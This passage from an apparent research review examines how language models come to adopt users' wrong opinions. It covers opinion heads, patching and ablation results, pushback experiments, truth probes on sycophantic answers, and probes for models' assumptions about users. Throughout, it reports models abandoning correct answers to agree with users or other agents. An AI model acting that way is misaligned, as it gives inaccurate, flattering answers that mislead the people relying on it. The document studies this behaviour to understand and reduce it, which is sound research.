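- The label-swapped prompt has no opinion, but helium now has the label (B) and hydrogen has (D). The model answers (B), and is right.

The deceptive and label-swapped runs end in the same letter for different reasons. A component that finds the answer and outputs it should behave differently in the plain and label-swapped runs, because the correct letter has changed. A component that handles only the user's opinion should matter only when the researchers compare the plain run with the deceptive one.

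Chen and colleagues kept a question only if the model answered it correctly, still chose that answer after every swap of labels and texts, and changed its answer to match at least one wrong user opinion. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer this way on 32.8% of the questions it could answer correctly. The experiments therefore show how the model comes to adopt a wrong opinion, but provide little evidence about why it keeps the correct answer on the other two-thirds.

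The team then patched the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time, copying from the plain run into each of the other two. They measured how far each patch restored the original answer. Let Δ be the logit of the plain run's answer minus the logit of the answer in the changed run (deceptive or label-swapped). The normalised logit difference is

recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_changed) / (Δ_plain − Δ_changed).

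Suppose (D) leads (B) by 4 in the plain run (Δ = +4) and trails it by 2 in the deceptive run (Δ = −2). If a patch raises Δ from −2 to +1, the recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch undid half of the opinion's effect. A recovery of 0 means the patch left Δ unchanged, and 1 means it restored Δ to its value in the plain run.

For the label-swapped prompt, recovery in Llama stayed near zero up to layer 16 and jumped at layer 17, where the logit lens also first shows an answer. For the deceptive prompt, recovery began to rise around layer 12. So by about layer 12 the vector at the last token already contains something that pushes the model towards the user's answer, several layers before any answer is readable. Chen and colleagues call the early step opinion registration and the later one answer retrieval. The late-layer shift that Wang and colleagues saw would then be where the opinion's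 influence becomes visible, after it has already begun.

### The heads that carry the opinion

Attention heads bring information from the user's sentence to the last token, so Chen and colleagues next patched them individually. From layer 17 onwards, largely the same heads mattered for the deceptive and label-swapped prompts (correlation r = 0.85). These are the answer retrieval heads, which the model needs for any question. Before layer 17, a small group of heads had a strong effect with the deceptive prompt but little effect with the label-swapped one. Chen and colleagues call these opinion heads.

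Probes on the heads' outputs support the distinction. In the deceptive run, probes on the opinion heads predict the user's answer well and the correct answer poorly. In the plain run, they predict neither strongly. Probes on the retrieval heads predict whichever answer the model is about to give. Opinion heads also seem to differ from heads that signal a false statement, which *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) investigates.

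Research on persuasive text helps explain how the retrieval heads come to pick the wrong option. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) placed a misleading argument before the options and traced much of its effect in Llama 3 to one head in layer 17. The head copies whichever option it attends to, without reasoning about the evidence, and the argument changes where it attends. Restoring only the head's attention pattern from a run without the argument raised the probability of the correct option by 42 points, compared with 47 for restoring its entire output. A stated opinion may redirect the retrieval heads in a similar way, but not by an identical route. In the persuasion study, earlier heads mark the option tokens themselves, whereas opinion heads write to the last token of the prompt.

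Opinion heads appear to write a pointer to the user's answer rather than the answer itself. Chen and colleagues tested this with trivia questions by copying a head's output from one question into an unrelated one. If the output contained the idea of hydrogen, for example, "hydrogen" should become more likely in the new prompt. This happened with the retrieval heads. The effect was only about a fifth as large with Llama's opinion heads, as one would expect if their output means something like "the option the user named", which refers to nothing useful in another prompt.

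Patching only the four strongest opinion heads in Llama reduced agreement from 100% to 13.5%. The starting rate was 100% because the sample was chosen so that every deceptive run ended in agreement. The signal is spread across more heads in the other two models, where patching ten heads reduced agreement to 18.6% in Mistral-7B and 23.0% in Gemma-2-9B.

Ablation is a cruder intervention because it removes everything a head does, not just the part that changes with the opinion. But ablating a single head in Llama restored the correct answer on up to 44% of the deceptive prompts, and no single ablation reduced accuracy on plain prompts by more than 6 points. Ablating the best single head restored 16% in Mistral and 18% in Gemma. Ablating a small set of heads together removed most of Llama's agreement with the user and did little damage to its answers to plain prompts.

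This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe or a steering vector, because the model adopts the user's wrong answer without any steering and returns to the correct one when the signal is removed. But in every test question, the user was wrong and the model would otherwise have answered correctly. The same heads may also let a model use correct suggestions from a better-informed user, in which case ablating them would make it less sycophantic but also less able to learn from the conversation.

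### Other ways of stating an opinion

A head that reacts to the letter in "(B)" would matter little outside multiple-choice tests, so Chen and colleagues repeated the search for early heads with three other kinds of opinion, and then with pushback. The table compares each result for Llama with the result from the original multiple-choice format.

| Format | Correlation of head effects | Shared heads among the top ten |
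|---|---|---|
| Free-form trivia, with no options | 0.85 | 8 |
| Two turns: the model answers, then the user proposes another answer | 0.73 | 8 |
| The opinion only describes the answer | 0.86 | 8 |
| Pushback with no proposed answer | 0.27 | 4 |

The description test is the hardest of the first three. The user says they believe the answer is "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars", without naming hydrogen or its letter. The description shares no words with the option, so a head can't pass by matching and copying a word. Chen and colleagues also found that none of the ten opinion heads is an induction head, a well-known type that copies whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

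These heads therefore respond to what the user thinks the answer is, even when the wording differs, which makes them one of the better-supported parts of a user model. They indicate which answer the user favours, but nothing in these experiments suggests that they also represent how strongly the user holds that view or how the user would react to a correction.

### Pushback without a proposed answer

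The last row of the table comes from a small change of wording. In both the two-turn and pushback formats, the user says "I don't think that's right." The user then proposes (B) in the two-turn format, but only asks "Are you sure?" in the pushback format. When the user proposes no answer, most of the strongest opinion heads drop out of the top ten. Some of the heads that replace them favour the model's original answer in the two-turn format but work against it in the pushback format.

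Probes showed that several of these heads strongly encode the original, correct answer after the pushback. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads suppress this answer, so the model chooses another option. The data fit this conclusion but support it only indirectly, by showing that the heads encode the original answer and that patching them helps restore it. The conclusion also depends mainly on Llama, which changed its answer after pushback on 38.6% of the questions it could answer correctly. The rate was 10.7% for Mistral, which showed a similar change of heads, and 0.8% for Gemma, which left too few cases to analyse.

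*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) describes similar suppression by heads that lower the score of a model's original answer when a question is negated. One head lowers the score of "Red" without raising that of "Blue", the answer the model goes on to give. If pushback works similarly, a model might sometimes drop its answer without having another to give. Aamir and Bin Adil found that Llama-3.2-1B abandoned a correct answer without committing to another in 8.2% of exchanges, compared with 1.4% for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

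The different heads also help explain why Huang and Zhang found almost no correlation between giving in to opinions and giving in to challenges. A model could have strong opinion heads and weak suppression, or the reverse.

Genadi and colleagues tested how Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B respond to pushback on longer answers. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods. The model answered a question, the user replied that the answer didn't sound right, and the model answered again. Gemma's answer changed from right to wrong on 21% of the questions and from wrong to right on 11%.

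Probes on the residual stream and the MLPs could detect when the model gave in, but steering worked best in the attention heads. Only a small group of heads in the middle layers was informative. The table shows the share of initially correct answers that became wrong after the user pushed back.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Attention heads, probe direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |
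| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| MLPs, probe direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |

Steering lowered Llama's rate by 27 points, but a random direction in the same heads lowered it by 9, so about a third of the drop might come from any disturbance of that size. Gemma improved by only 6 points, though random steering made it worse. The directions also transferred unevenly to other questions. Gemma's rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU, but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on a set of science exam questions. For Llama on MMLU, the simple instruction worked as well as steering.

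Genadi and colleagues measured where attention heads attended while the model was writing its apology and its second answer. The 32 heads with the most accurate probes concentrated on the end of the dialogue, including the user's expression of doubt, while the 32 with the least accurate probes spread their attention more evenly. This suggests that the heads with accurate probes carry the user's doubt into the new answer and give less weight to the original answer.

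The end of the dialogue also includes the model's own words. When the model gives in, its replies tend to open with phrases like "You are absolutely correct to question me!", so the heads and the probes may partly be tracking the apology. But the direction must control more than the apology, because in one example the steered model still apologised and then gave the correct answer, that *Tyrannosaurus* lived closer in time to humans than to *Stegosaurus*.

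Resisting pushback also seems to be partly separate from getting facts right. When Genadi and colleagues steered Gemma along a direction that earlier researchers had linked to truthful answers, both its first and second answers became more accurate, but it abandoned correct answers about as often as before. The probe weights for truthfulness and for giving in were only weakly opposed, with an average cosine similarity of −0.22, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite.

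The heads that Genadi and colleagues identified may be the same as Chen and colleagues' suppression heads, but the studies don't establish this. They used different models, and Chen and colleagues selected heads by their causal effect just before the new answer, while Genadi and colleagues selected them by how well a probe could read them.

### When the model has room to think

Pushback doesn't have to make answers worse. Let a be the share of questions a model first gets right, c the share of its wrong answers that it corrects after pushback, and k the share of its right answers that it abandons. Pushback then gains (1 − a)c and loses ak, so it helps on balance when

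a < c / (c + k).

*Room to Reconsider* (2026) states that pushback raises a model's accuracy only if the model corrects more wrong answers than it abandons right ones. After pushback, Gemma-3-4B corrected about 23% of its wrong answers (11/47) and abandoned about 40% of its right ones (21/52). At those rates, pushback would help only if fewer than about 37% of its initial answers were right. In fact 52% were, and its accuracy fell.

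The length of the model's reply can determine whether pushback lowers or raises accuracy. In three tests with Qwen models, *Room to Reconsider* allowed the model to write either 96 or 1,024 tokens before its final answer. Pushback left accuracy unchanged or lowered it by up to 2.6 points with the short limit, but raised it by 3.8 to 5.7 points with the long one. With short replies, a probe trained only on cases where the model corrected a mistake could help predict when it would abandon a correct answer. The activations at that stage may therefore reflect how ready the model is to change its answer, whether or not the change is a good one. With long replies, the probe did not improve on predictions based on the model's confidence.

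Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which leaves even more room for a user's opinion to change the answer. Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, looked for the sentences where such models commit to the user's mistake. They tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on school science questions that each model usually got right when asked neutrally. The user first talked with the model about their worries or experiences, then asked the question and suggested a wrong answer.

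To measure a sentence's importance, Duszenko and colleagues cut the reasoning off just before the sentence and had the model finish 20 times, then did the same with the cut just after it. The sentence's importance is the accuracy without it minus the accuracy with it. If 16 of the 20 continuations without the sentence reach the right answer and 4 of the 20 with it do, its importance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. They call a sentence a sycophantic anchor when its importance is at least 0.5.

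In one example, a user mentions that a tsunami destroyed her grandmother's village, then asks which events are most common at the boundaries of tectonic plates. The correct answer is earthquakes and volcanoes, but she suggests tidal waves and sedimentation. The first four sentences of the model's reasoning favour the correct answer, but the fifth mentions the destroyed village and leans towards her suggestion. At that sentence, the log of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the suggested answer's falls from +5.4 to −2.4.

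In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which the team studied most closely, 87% of the traces that ended in agreement contained at least one such anchor. The anchors clustered between 5% and 15% of the way through the reasoning. Across the four models, probes predicted a sycophantic anchor with 73% to 78% accuracy at the anchor, but only 55% to 68% at the end of the prompt, where guessing gives 50%. Duszenko and colleagues conclude that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning and isn't already determined by the prompt.

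This late commitment is compatible with the finding that Llama registers a user's opinion before it has produced any tokens, because the two studies measure different things. Opinion heads show that information about the user's answer has reached the end of the prompt. The probes in *Sycophantic Anchors* are meant to predict whether the model will act on that information. Every prompt there contains a wrong suggestion, so detecting the suggestion wouldn't help a probe tell the cases apart. In a one-letter answer, the model has to settle on an answer in the few layers that remain. In a long chain of reasoning, attention heads can return to the user's suggestion at every new token, and each sentence the model writes becomes further context for the next. Patching the opinion heads while a reasoning model writes would test this explanation directly, but neither team did so.

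The evidence for a gradual build-up is also uneven. In the smallest model, accuracy at the end of the prompt was already 68%, well above chance, so the prompt contains some indication of what will happen. Part of the later signal may also come from the words themselves. In a related test, a classifier that only counted words detected anchors better than the activation probe in Falcon-H1R and equally well in one of the Qwen models, but the probe beat it by 15 points in the Llama model.

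A model can reason correctly and still choose the wrong answer when a user states a wrong opinion. Joswin and colleagues describe a question about a patient with diabetes in which Gemma-2-9B worked out the correct pattern of test results, with or without a physician's wrong hint. With the hint, though, it chose an option that contradicted its reasoning. A hand-picked example can't show how often this happens, but it is what one would expect if an opinion can change which answer the model retrieves without changing the facts it has learned.

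These detailed accounts all come from small models. Chen and colleagues used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and leave open whether larger ones work the same way. The tasks are also narrow, since each question has a known correct answer and the user's opinion favours a specific competing answer. The retired engineer who hopes her friend's restaurant will make money doesn't name a particular answer. Her optimism could affect which risks the reply mentions, how prominently and in what tone. A pointer to one favoured answer doesn't obviously explain such changes.

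## Whether the model registers the error when it agrees

Suppose a user believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and a model agrees. The model's activations may not distinguish this claim from a true one. Or they may mark it as false, and later parts of the network produce agreement anyway. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, by Manav Pandey, calls the first case "blind agreement" and the second "registered-but-overridden".

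If a model registers a user's error while agreeing with it, the model contains a signal about the truth alongside whatever pushes it towards agreement, and researchers might be able to read or strengthen one without the other. Otherwise, the model contains only the agreeable answer.

### A person's belief and the truth

A model can register a user's error only if it represents what the user believes separately from what is true. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for this separation in Mistral-7B using short stories. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. They paired each story with a statement, such as that the pitcher contains almond milk. They then trained one set of probes on every attention head to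 predict whether the statement was true, and another set to predict whether Noor would believe it.

Many heads predicted the truth accurately. Most did no better than guessing on Noor's belief, but a group in the middle layers predicted it correctly more than 80% of the time. Some heads predicted both the truth and Noor's belief.

When asked what a character believes, Mistral answered correctly in 95% of the stories where the character saw the change but in only 33% of those where the character missed it. Steering its activations along the direction for "the character believes this and it is false" raised accuracy to 66% when the character missed the change and lowered it to 85% when the character saw it. Random directions had almost no effect. The activations therefore contained information about mistaken beliefs that the unsteered model often failed to use.

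Noor is a character in a story, though, and the model answers correctly when it reports her belief. A sycophantic model instead adopts the user's belief as its own answer. Later work, such as *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), also studies how models track characters' beliefs, but applying these findings to users requires separate evidence.

A network that holds several people's beliefs also creates a problem for anyone looking for the truth in it, because a probe may find the wrong belief. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, demonstrated this with probes that learn without an answer key. A leading method of this kind, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two texts, one ending in "yes" and one in "no". It then looks for a probe p whose outputs on the two texts behave like the probabilities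 of a statement and its negation, by minimising

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. Properties other than truth can also meet these conditions. For any property of the question, such as mentioning a banana, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h has zero loss, so a banana detector does as well as a truth detector would.

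The same thing happened in practice. On film reviews, such probes normally learned whether the review was positive. When Farquhar and colleagues added a sentence giving the randomly chosen opinion of an expert called Alice, the probes for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, learned Alice's opinion instead. The researchers point out that a probe could do this just by checking whether two words in the prompt match. That explanation works less well for another of their tests, in which the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted the answer she would give about a new company, although the prompt didn't include that answer.

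Probes trained on correct answers as labels did well in all of these experiments, and most later studies of truth in activations have used labels too. But labels can also mislead. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) builds on a finding by Long and colleagues that when a prompt tells a model to answer falsely, probes can predict the instructed answer. A probe can therefore track what the model is about to output, which in a sycophantic reply is the user's mistake.

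### The heads that respond to wrong claims

Pandey compared two tasks built from trivia questions. In the sycophancy task, the user states an answer, which may be right or wrong, and asks "Am I correct?" In the other task, the model judges whether a statement is true or false, and no user has endorsed it. The two tasks use different questions, so a head can't score well on both by responding to the same names or facts. Each head's importance in a task is

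importance = ‖W(v̄_wrong − v̄_right)‖,

where v̄ is the head's average output for wrong or right claims before the matrix W writes it into the residual stream, and the double bars give a vector's length. A head scores highly if what it writes differs a lot between wrong claims and right ones.

For a model with N heads, Pandey took about √N of the highest-scoring heads in each task and counted how many appeared in both lists. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so each list had 15, and 13 heads appeared in both, compared with about one expected by chance. Across twelve models from five companies, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. In Gemma, it fell to 5 of 15 when the comparison task no longer involved judging whether something was correct, so the overlap depends on correctness in particular.

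Setting the output of the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero raised the model's agreement with wrong claims from 28% to 81%, but barely changed its accuracy on the true-or-false task, which went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that these heads control deference and not knowledge, and that the model registers the error but agrees anyway.

The heads do not control every kind of agreement with the user. Many of the same heads rank highly on matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but they write in a different direction. The cosine similarity between the opinion and sycophancy directions had an absolute value below 0.14 in every model tested. Silencing the heads that all three tasks share had small, inconsistent effects on agreement with opinions. It lowered the agreement rate by 6.5 percentage points in Llama 3.3 70B and made Gemma slightly more likely to agree. This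 makes sense if the heads mainly signal falsehood, since an opinion about pizza can't be factually wrong.

### The missing evidence about agreement

The silencing experiment is good evidence that the heads help Gemma resist wrong claims. Gemma resisted 72% of them before the intervention, and silencing the heads turned most of those cases into agreement. But the claim that the model registers the error and agrees anyway is about the other 28%. Gemma already agreed in those cases, so silencing the heads can't show whether they had been signalling an error.

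The importance scores have the same limitation, because they average over all wrong claims, including the ones the model rejected. A strong signal in the rejected cases could produce a high average even if the signal was absent whenever the model agreed.

Only one of Pandey's analyses separates the cases where the model agreed from those where it resisted. It applies the logit lens at each layer and measures the gap between the two groups. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the gap was widest before the final layer and then narrowed, which Pandey interprets as detection followed by a late override. But the gap doesn't show which answer the model favoured in either group, so the model may never have leaned towards the correction in the cases where it agreed. In Llama 3.1 70B, the gap was widest at the final layer, so this model didn't show the pattern.

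Gemma may have lacked the correct answer in some of the 28%, in which case there was no override. It got 31% of the neutral true-or-false questions wrong. If it labels a statement true when asked neutrally, it has no error to register when a user makes the same false statement.

### Why silencing different heads has opposite effects

Ablating the opinion heads described in the previous section makes a model agree less, but silencing Pandey's heads makes Gemma agree more. Chen and colleagues, who identified the opinion heads, argue that Pandey's heads probably reflect truthfulness rather than opinion, because Pandey found them by contrasting correct opinions with incorrect ones.

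Every prompt in that contrast contains an opinion. A head that passes on whichever answer the user named would act similarly in both groups, so the subtraction would cancel most of its contribution. Chen and colleagues instead compare a prompt that contains an opinion with one that doesn't, which keeps the opinion's contribution.

Both results could hold if, in simplified terms, the model agrees when o > e, where o is the push towards agreement from the user's opinion and e is the push against it from an error signal.

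- With o = 3 and e = 4, the model corrects the user. Silencing the error signal leaves 3 against 0, and it agrees.
- With o = 3 and e = 2, the model agrees. Silencing the opinion leaves 0 against 2, and it corrects the user.

In the second case, the model registers the error, but the signal is too weak to prevent agreement. The model would also agree if the error signal e were 0, and silencing the opinion would still stop it from agreeing. Neither experiment can therefore distinguish a weak error signal from no error signal when a model agrees, which is where the two accounts differ.

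This account also fits some models better than others. In Qwen3-8B, silencing the shared heads lowered agreement by 61 points, the opposite of the effect in Gemma. Qwen3-8B had agreed with every wrong claim in the test and scored 50% on the true-or-false task, the same as guessing, so it may have been giving one answer regardless of the question. If so, its results are weak evidence about sycophancy either way.

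In the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, replacing the shared heads' outputs with their averages had no clear effect on agreement, so the heads were not necessary for resisting the user. Pandey attributes this to backup pathways in large networks. That is plausible, but the result could also mean that a different set of heads is mainly responsible for resisting the user. Other interventions support a causal role for the shared heads. In both models, patching in their activations from runs with a correct claim moved the output about 13% of the way back to its value in those runs, while patching random heads had almost no effect. These experiments show that the shared heads can influence agreement, but not how much they normally do.

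### The same heads in Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B start from the same pretrained weights but differ in post-training. Llama 3.3 is much less sycophantic on Pandey's task, which makes the pair a natural experiment on the effects of post-training.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong claims | 39% | 3.5% |
| Shared heads in the two top-72 lists | 57 | 51 |
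| Rise in agreement after removing the sycophancy direction | 10.5 points | 27 points |

The "sycophancy direction" in the last row is the average difference between wrong and right claims by users. Removing it takes away information about whether the user is wrong, so the model agrees more often.

Pandey concludes that post-training masks the circuit without removing it. The surviving part responds to errors, so a developer would want to keep it, although "masks" makes it sound like a hidden fault. Removing the direction reversed about 28% of the cases Llama 3.3 had resisted, compared with about 17% for Llama 3.1, which suggests that the newer model relies more on this information when it corrects people. Post-training may have taught the model to act on a signal it already had.

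That can't be the only change, because even with the direction removed, Llama 3.3 agreed less often than Llama 3.1 (about 30% of the time versus about 50%).

The heads can also persist while sycophancy gets worse. Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral-7B with further preference training, was sycophantic 3.6 times as often as Mistral-7B, but the correlation between the head rankings for the two tasks stayed at 0.85. A model's ability to distinguish wrong claims from right ones is therefore a poor predictor of how often it will correct the user.

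### Truth probes on sycophantic answers

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested cases of agreement more directly. They first asked Llama 3.3 70B science and mathematics questions neutrally. They then repeated the questions, adding a user biography that claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and the user's own answer. They counted a reply as honest if the model kept its original answer and as a sycophantic lie if it switched to the user's, whether or not the original answer was correct.

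The researchers also trained probes on five other kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on one kind usually worked well on the others. The same probes had an AUROC of about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, barely better than guessing. If the model represented its sycophantic answers as false in the same way it represents ordinary false statements, these probes should have done much better.

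A probe trained on all the kinds together, including sycophantic lies, did well on every one. This means a general truth direction exists, but ordinary true and false statements aren't enough to find it. Ying and colleagues therefore propose that truth directions form a spectrum, with some working across many domains and others in only one.

The model may still not use the general direction to produce true answers. When Llama 3.1 8B was steered on a set of factual questions, most of the domain-specific directions slightly increased its preference for the correct answer, while the general direction slightly reduced it. In a version of the Alice problem, a probe trained on sycophantic lies could also learn to detect that the model has switched to the user's answer, which would separate the examples without any signal that the answer is false.

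Post-training seems to have made truth probes transfer less well to sycophantic lies. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth detected these lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the pretrained Llama 70B, but 0.62 in the chat version. The sycophancy questions were multiple-choice while the other examples were plain statements, which may explain some of the poor transfer but wouldn't explain why it was worse in the chat model.

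These results appear to conflict with Pandey's. Probes trained on Pandey's sycophancy task detected false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, and 0.61 in a fourth. Pandey suggests that ordinary probes pick up features specific to one task, while a difference in means isolates what the tasks share. But Pandey reports that those transfer figures come from ordinary logistic-regression probes on the whole residual stream, much like the ones Ying and colleagues used.

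The difference in labels is a better explanation. Pandey's probe learns to detect whether the user's claim is wrong, regardless of how the model answers. That is close to detecting whether a statement is false, so good transfer is unsurprising. The probe in the other study has to detect whether the model has just abandoned its own answer. A model could easily represent that the user's claim is wrong without representing its own change of answer as a falsehood.

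Ying and colleagues also show why a low cosine similarity between two directions, like the one Genadi and colleagues found between truthfulness and giving in, is weak evidence that they are unrelated. Activations in the 70B model have 8,192 dimensions, but their data varied mostly along fewer than 100. Two directions can look unrelated because they differ in dimensions where the activations hardly change. The researchers corrected for this with

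cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. The corrected similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between domains. The ordinary one explained 56%.

### What "knows" can mean

In the weakest sense, a model registers the user's error if it gives the right answer when asked neutrally. Many sycophancy tests use this definition. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) refines it by scoring the model's activations along a truth direction both in a neutral prompt and in an explanation written under pressure from the user. The neutral prompt shows whether the model can work out the right answer, but not whether it did so while agreeing with the user.

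Knowledge in this sense also comes in degrees. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) measures a model's "truth margin", or how strongly it favours the true answer over a wrong one before the user says anything. When the margin is small, slight pressure from the user is enough to change the answer.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured how much this matters. They asked seven models each question 50 or 100 times and calculated the entropy of the answers,

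H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of the samples that chose each option. If a model always gives the same answer, H = 0. If it splits evenly between two, H = 1. The user then suggested a new, incorrect option. On economics questions, the models switched to it 10.1% of the time on average when H was 0 and 37.6% of the time when it was higher. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 7.0% and 77.2%. The contrast was smaller for medical diagnosis, at 29.0% and 39.6%.

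Uncertainty therefore accounts for some apparent sycophancy, but models also abandon answers they had given every time they were asked. Even then, the model doesn't always know the correct answer, because Guo and colleagues didn't require the first answer to be correct, and a model can be consistently wrong.

A stronger sense of "knows" requires information that leads to the right answer to be present in the activations while the model gives the wrong one. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, tested this in a preregistered study that looked specifically at models that had given in. The pressure came from three scripted AI agents instead of a user. Each question had a hidden intermediate step. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, for instance, a model has to get to Spain, a word that appears nowhere in the conversation. The other agents all insist on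 Rome. If the model now answers "Rome", do its activations still contain "Spain"? (This example only illustrates the design. In practice, the models gave in almost entirely on questions about where people were born or studied.)

Ni and Zou looked for the intermediate step with a variant of the logit lens that accounts for how later layers usually transform a vector. The score is how often the original step ranked among the top 100 tokens, minus the same figure for an unrelated control. They ran the test both with the model's earlier answer visible in the conversation and with it hidden.

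| Model | Earlier answer visible | Earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.25 |

When the answer was hidden, all four models still represented the original step while stating the majority's answer, so they must have computed that step from the question. In the two Qwen models, this information could also change the answer. Pushing the activations towards the original step restored the original answer in up to 41% of cases for the smaller model and 19% for the larger, compared with 8% and 9% for a control. The same push had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

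A low score doesn't show that the model has given up its original view. When a coordinator told the agents what to say, scores fell to almost zero in three of the models, perhaps because a model that is given an answer doesn't need to compute one.

Ni and Zou caution that representing the original step isn't the same as believing it. It also isn't the same as registering an error, because "Spain" in the activations isn't a signal that "Rome" is wrong. The models that gave in often represented the step behind the majority's answer too.

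Reasoning models provide similar evidence in their output probabilities. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examines cases where a model's written reasoning keeps the right answer but the model gives a wrong final answer under pressure. In 84% of them, the correct letter was still the most probable of the four options immediately after the reasoning. In these cases, the model still had the right answer available just before it responded, although next-token probabilities don't show what happened inside the model.

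In the strongest sense of "knows", the one in Pandey's title, the model's activations must mark the user's claim as false in the same runs where the model endorses it. That remains unproven. Models clearly can distinguish wrong claims from right ones, and some retain the information needed for the right answer while giving another. But the best evidence for an error signal comes mainly from cases where the model resists the user's claim, and Ying and colleagues found almost nothing when they tried ordinary truth probes on cases of agreement.

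## How a model represents what the user is looking for

The retired engineer who asks about her friend's restaurant might want scrutiny or approval, and her message may not make clear which. A model that treats her as wanting approval will probably reply more warmly and less critically, even if it has judged her expertise and opinion correctly. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) tested whether such guesses help cause social sycophancy. They call the guesses assumptions for convenience, without claiming that models have beliefs.

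### Asking a model for its assumptions

In the first method, the team prompts the model to list its "top three possible mental models" of the user, with a probability for each, before replying. When one user asked whether it was wrong to ignore reserved parking signs at supermarkets, GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.5 that the user was annoyed by exclusive parking, 0.3 that they suspected they were in the wrong and wanted reassurance, and 0.2 that they resented social rules.

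The researchers collected such lists for 500 prompts from each of six datasets. In the three that contain personal dilemmas, the word "validation" appeared in 26% of the assumptions, and "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase. In WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, "validation" appeared in 2%. When patients or relatives asked questions based on a false belief about cancer, "seeking reassurance" appeared in 11% of the assumptions.

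The team used a second prompt to get nine measurements, each scored between 0 and 1. Five cover types of support from a psychological classification, and the researchers added the other four because they expected them to be linked to sycophancy. The table shows the scores Llama 3.3 70B gave for a user who had told a coworker that being fat is unhealthy. The user asks whether this was wrong and admits that nobody had wanted the advice.

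| Assumption about the user | Expected effect on sycophancy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks validation | More | 0.6 |
| Seeks emotional support | More | 0.6 |
| Seeks companionship | More | 0.2 |
| Seeks to belong to a group | More | 0.1 |
| Is right | More | 0.2 |
| Knows more about the situation than the model | More | 0.4 |
| Seeks objectivity | Less | 0.8 |
| Seeks information and guidance | Less | 0.3 |
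| Seeks practical help | Less | 0.0 |

The scores don't have to add up to 1, so a user can be rated as wanting both validation and objectivity. According to Llama's explanations, this user wants understanding but is also open to being told they were wrong. The low score for being right means that if the model went on to reassure this user, it would do so despite having rated them as probably in the wrong.

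Three human annotators scored 90 of the prompts on the same nine dimensions. The scores from the three strongest models matched theirs with an average AUROC of about 0.72, and about 0.9 for emotional support. The annotators hadn't written the prompts, so this shows that the models' scores roughly agree with other readers' guesses, and both could still be wrong about what the user wanted.

Asking a model for its assumptions can also change its reply. Replies written after the nine scores were sometimes more sycophantic than those written without them. The question may therefore produce some of what a model reports, a problem that also affected the "reading" probes in the 2024 dashboard study. Probes on the activations avoid this problem when used, because they need only the user's message.

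### Probes for the assumptions

Cheng and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the scores from the activations of Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. For a prompt of T tokens, they averaged the activations h at one layer over all the tokens and computed a predicted score ŷ:

h̄ = (1/T) Σ hₜ,  ŷ = v·h̄ + b,

where v is the learned direction and b a constant. They trained a separate probe for each assumption and each source of scores, 63 in all, on about 10,000 prompts and tested them on another 2,500.

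Probe accuracy, measured as R² (the share of the variation in the scores that the probe accounts for), averaged 0.64 for the 70B model and 0.50 for the 8B model. Emotional support was the easiest assumption to predict, with a mean R² of 0.91 in the 70B model, while objectivity-seeking and the user being right were the hardest.

A probe could get a good R² just by recognising the dataset, since trivia questions rarely come from people who want comfort. The researchers therefore also calculated the AUROC within each dataset and averaged the results. The average was 0.81 to 0.85 for the 70B model and 0.72 to 0.81 for the 8B model, depending on which model had supplied the scores. This AUROC measures how well the probe separates scores above 0.7 from scores below 0.3, so it leaves out the ambiguous prompts in between. Probes trained only on advice questions did only slightly worse on the other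 datasets.

### An assumption or the wording

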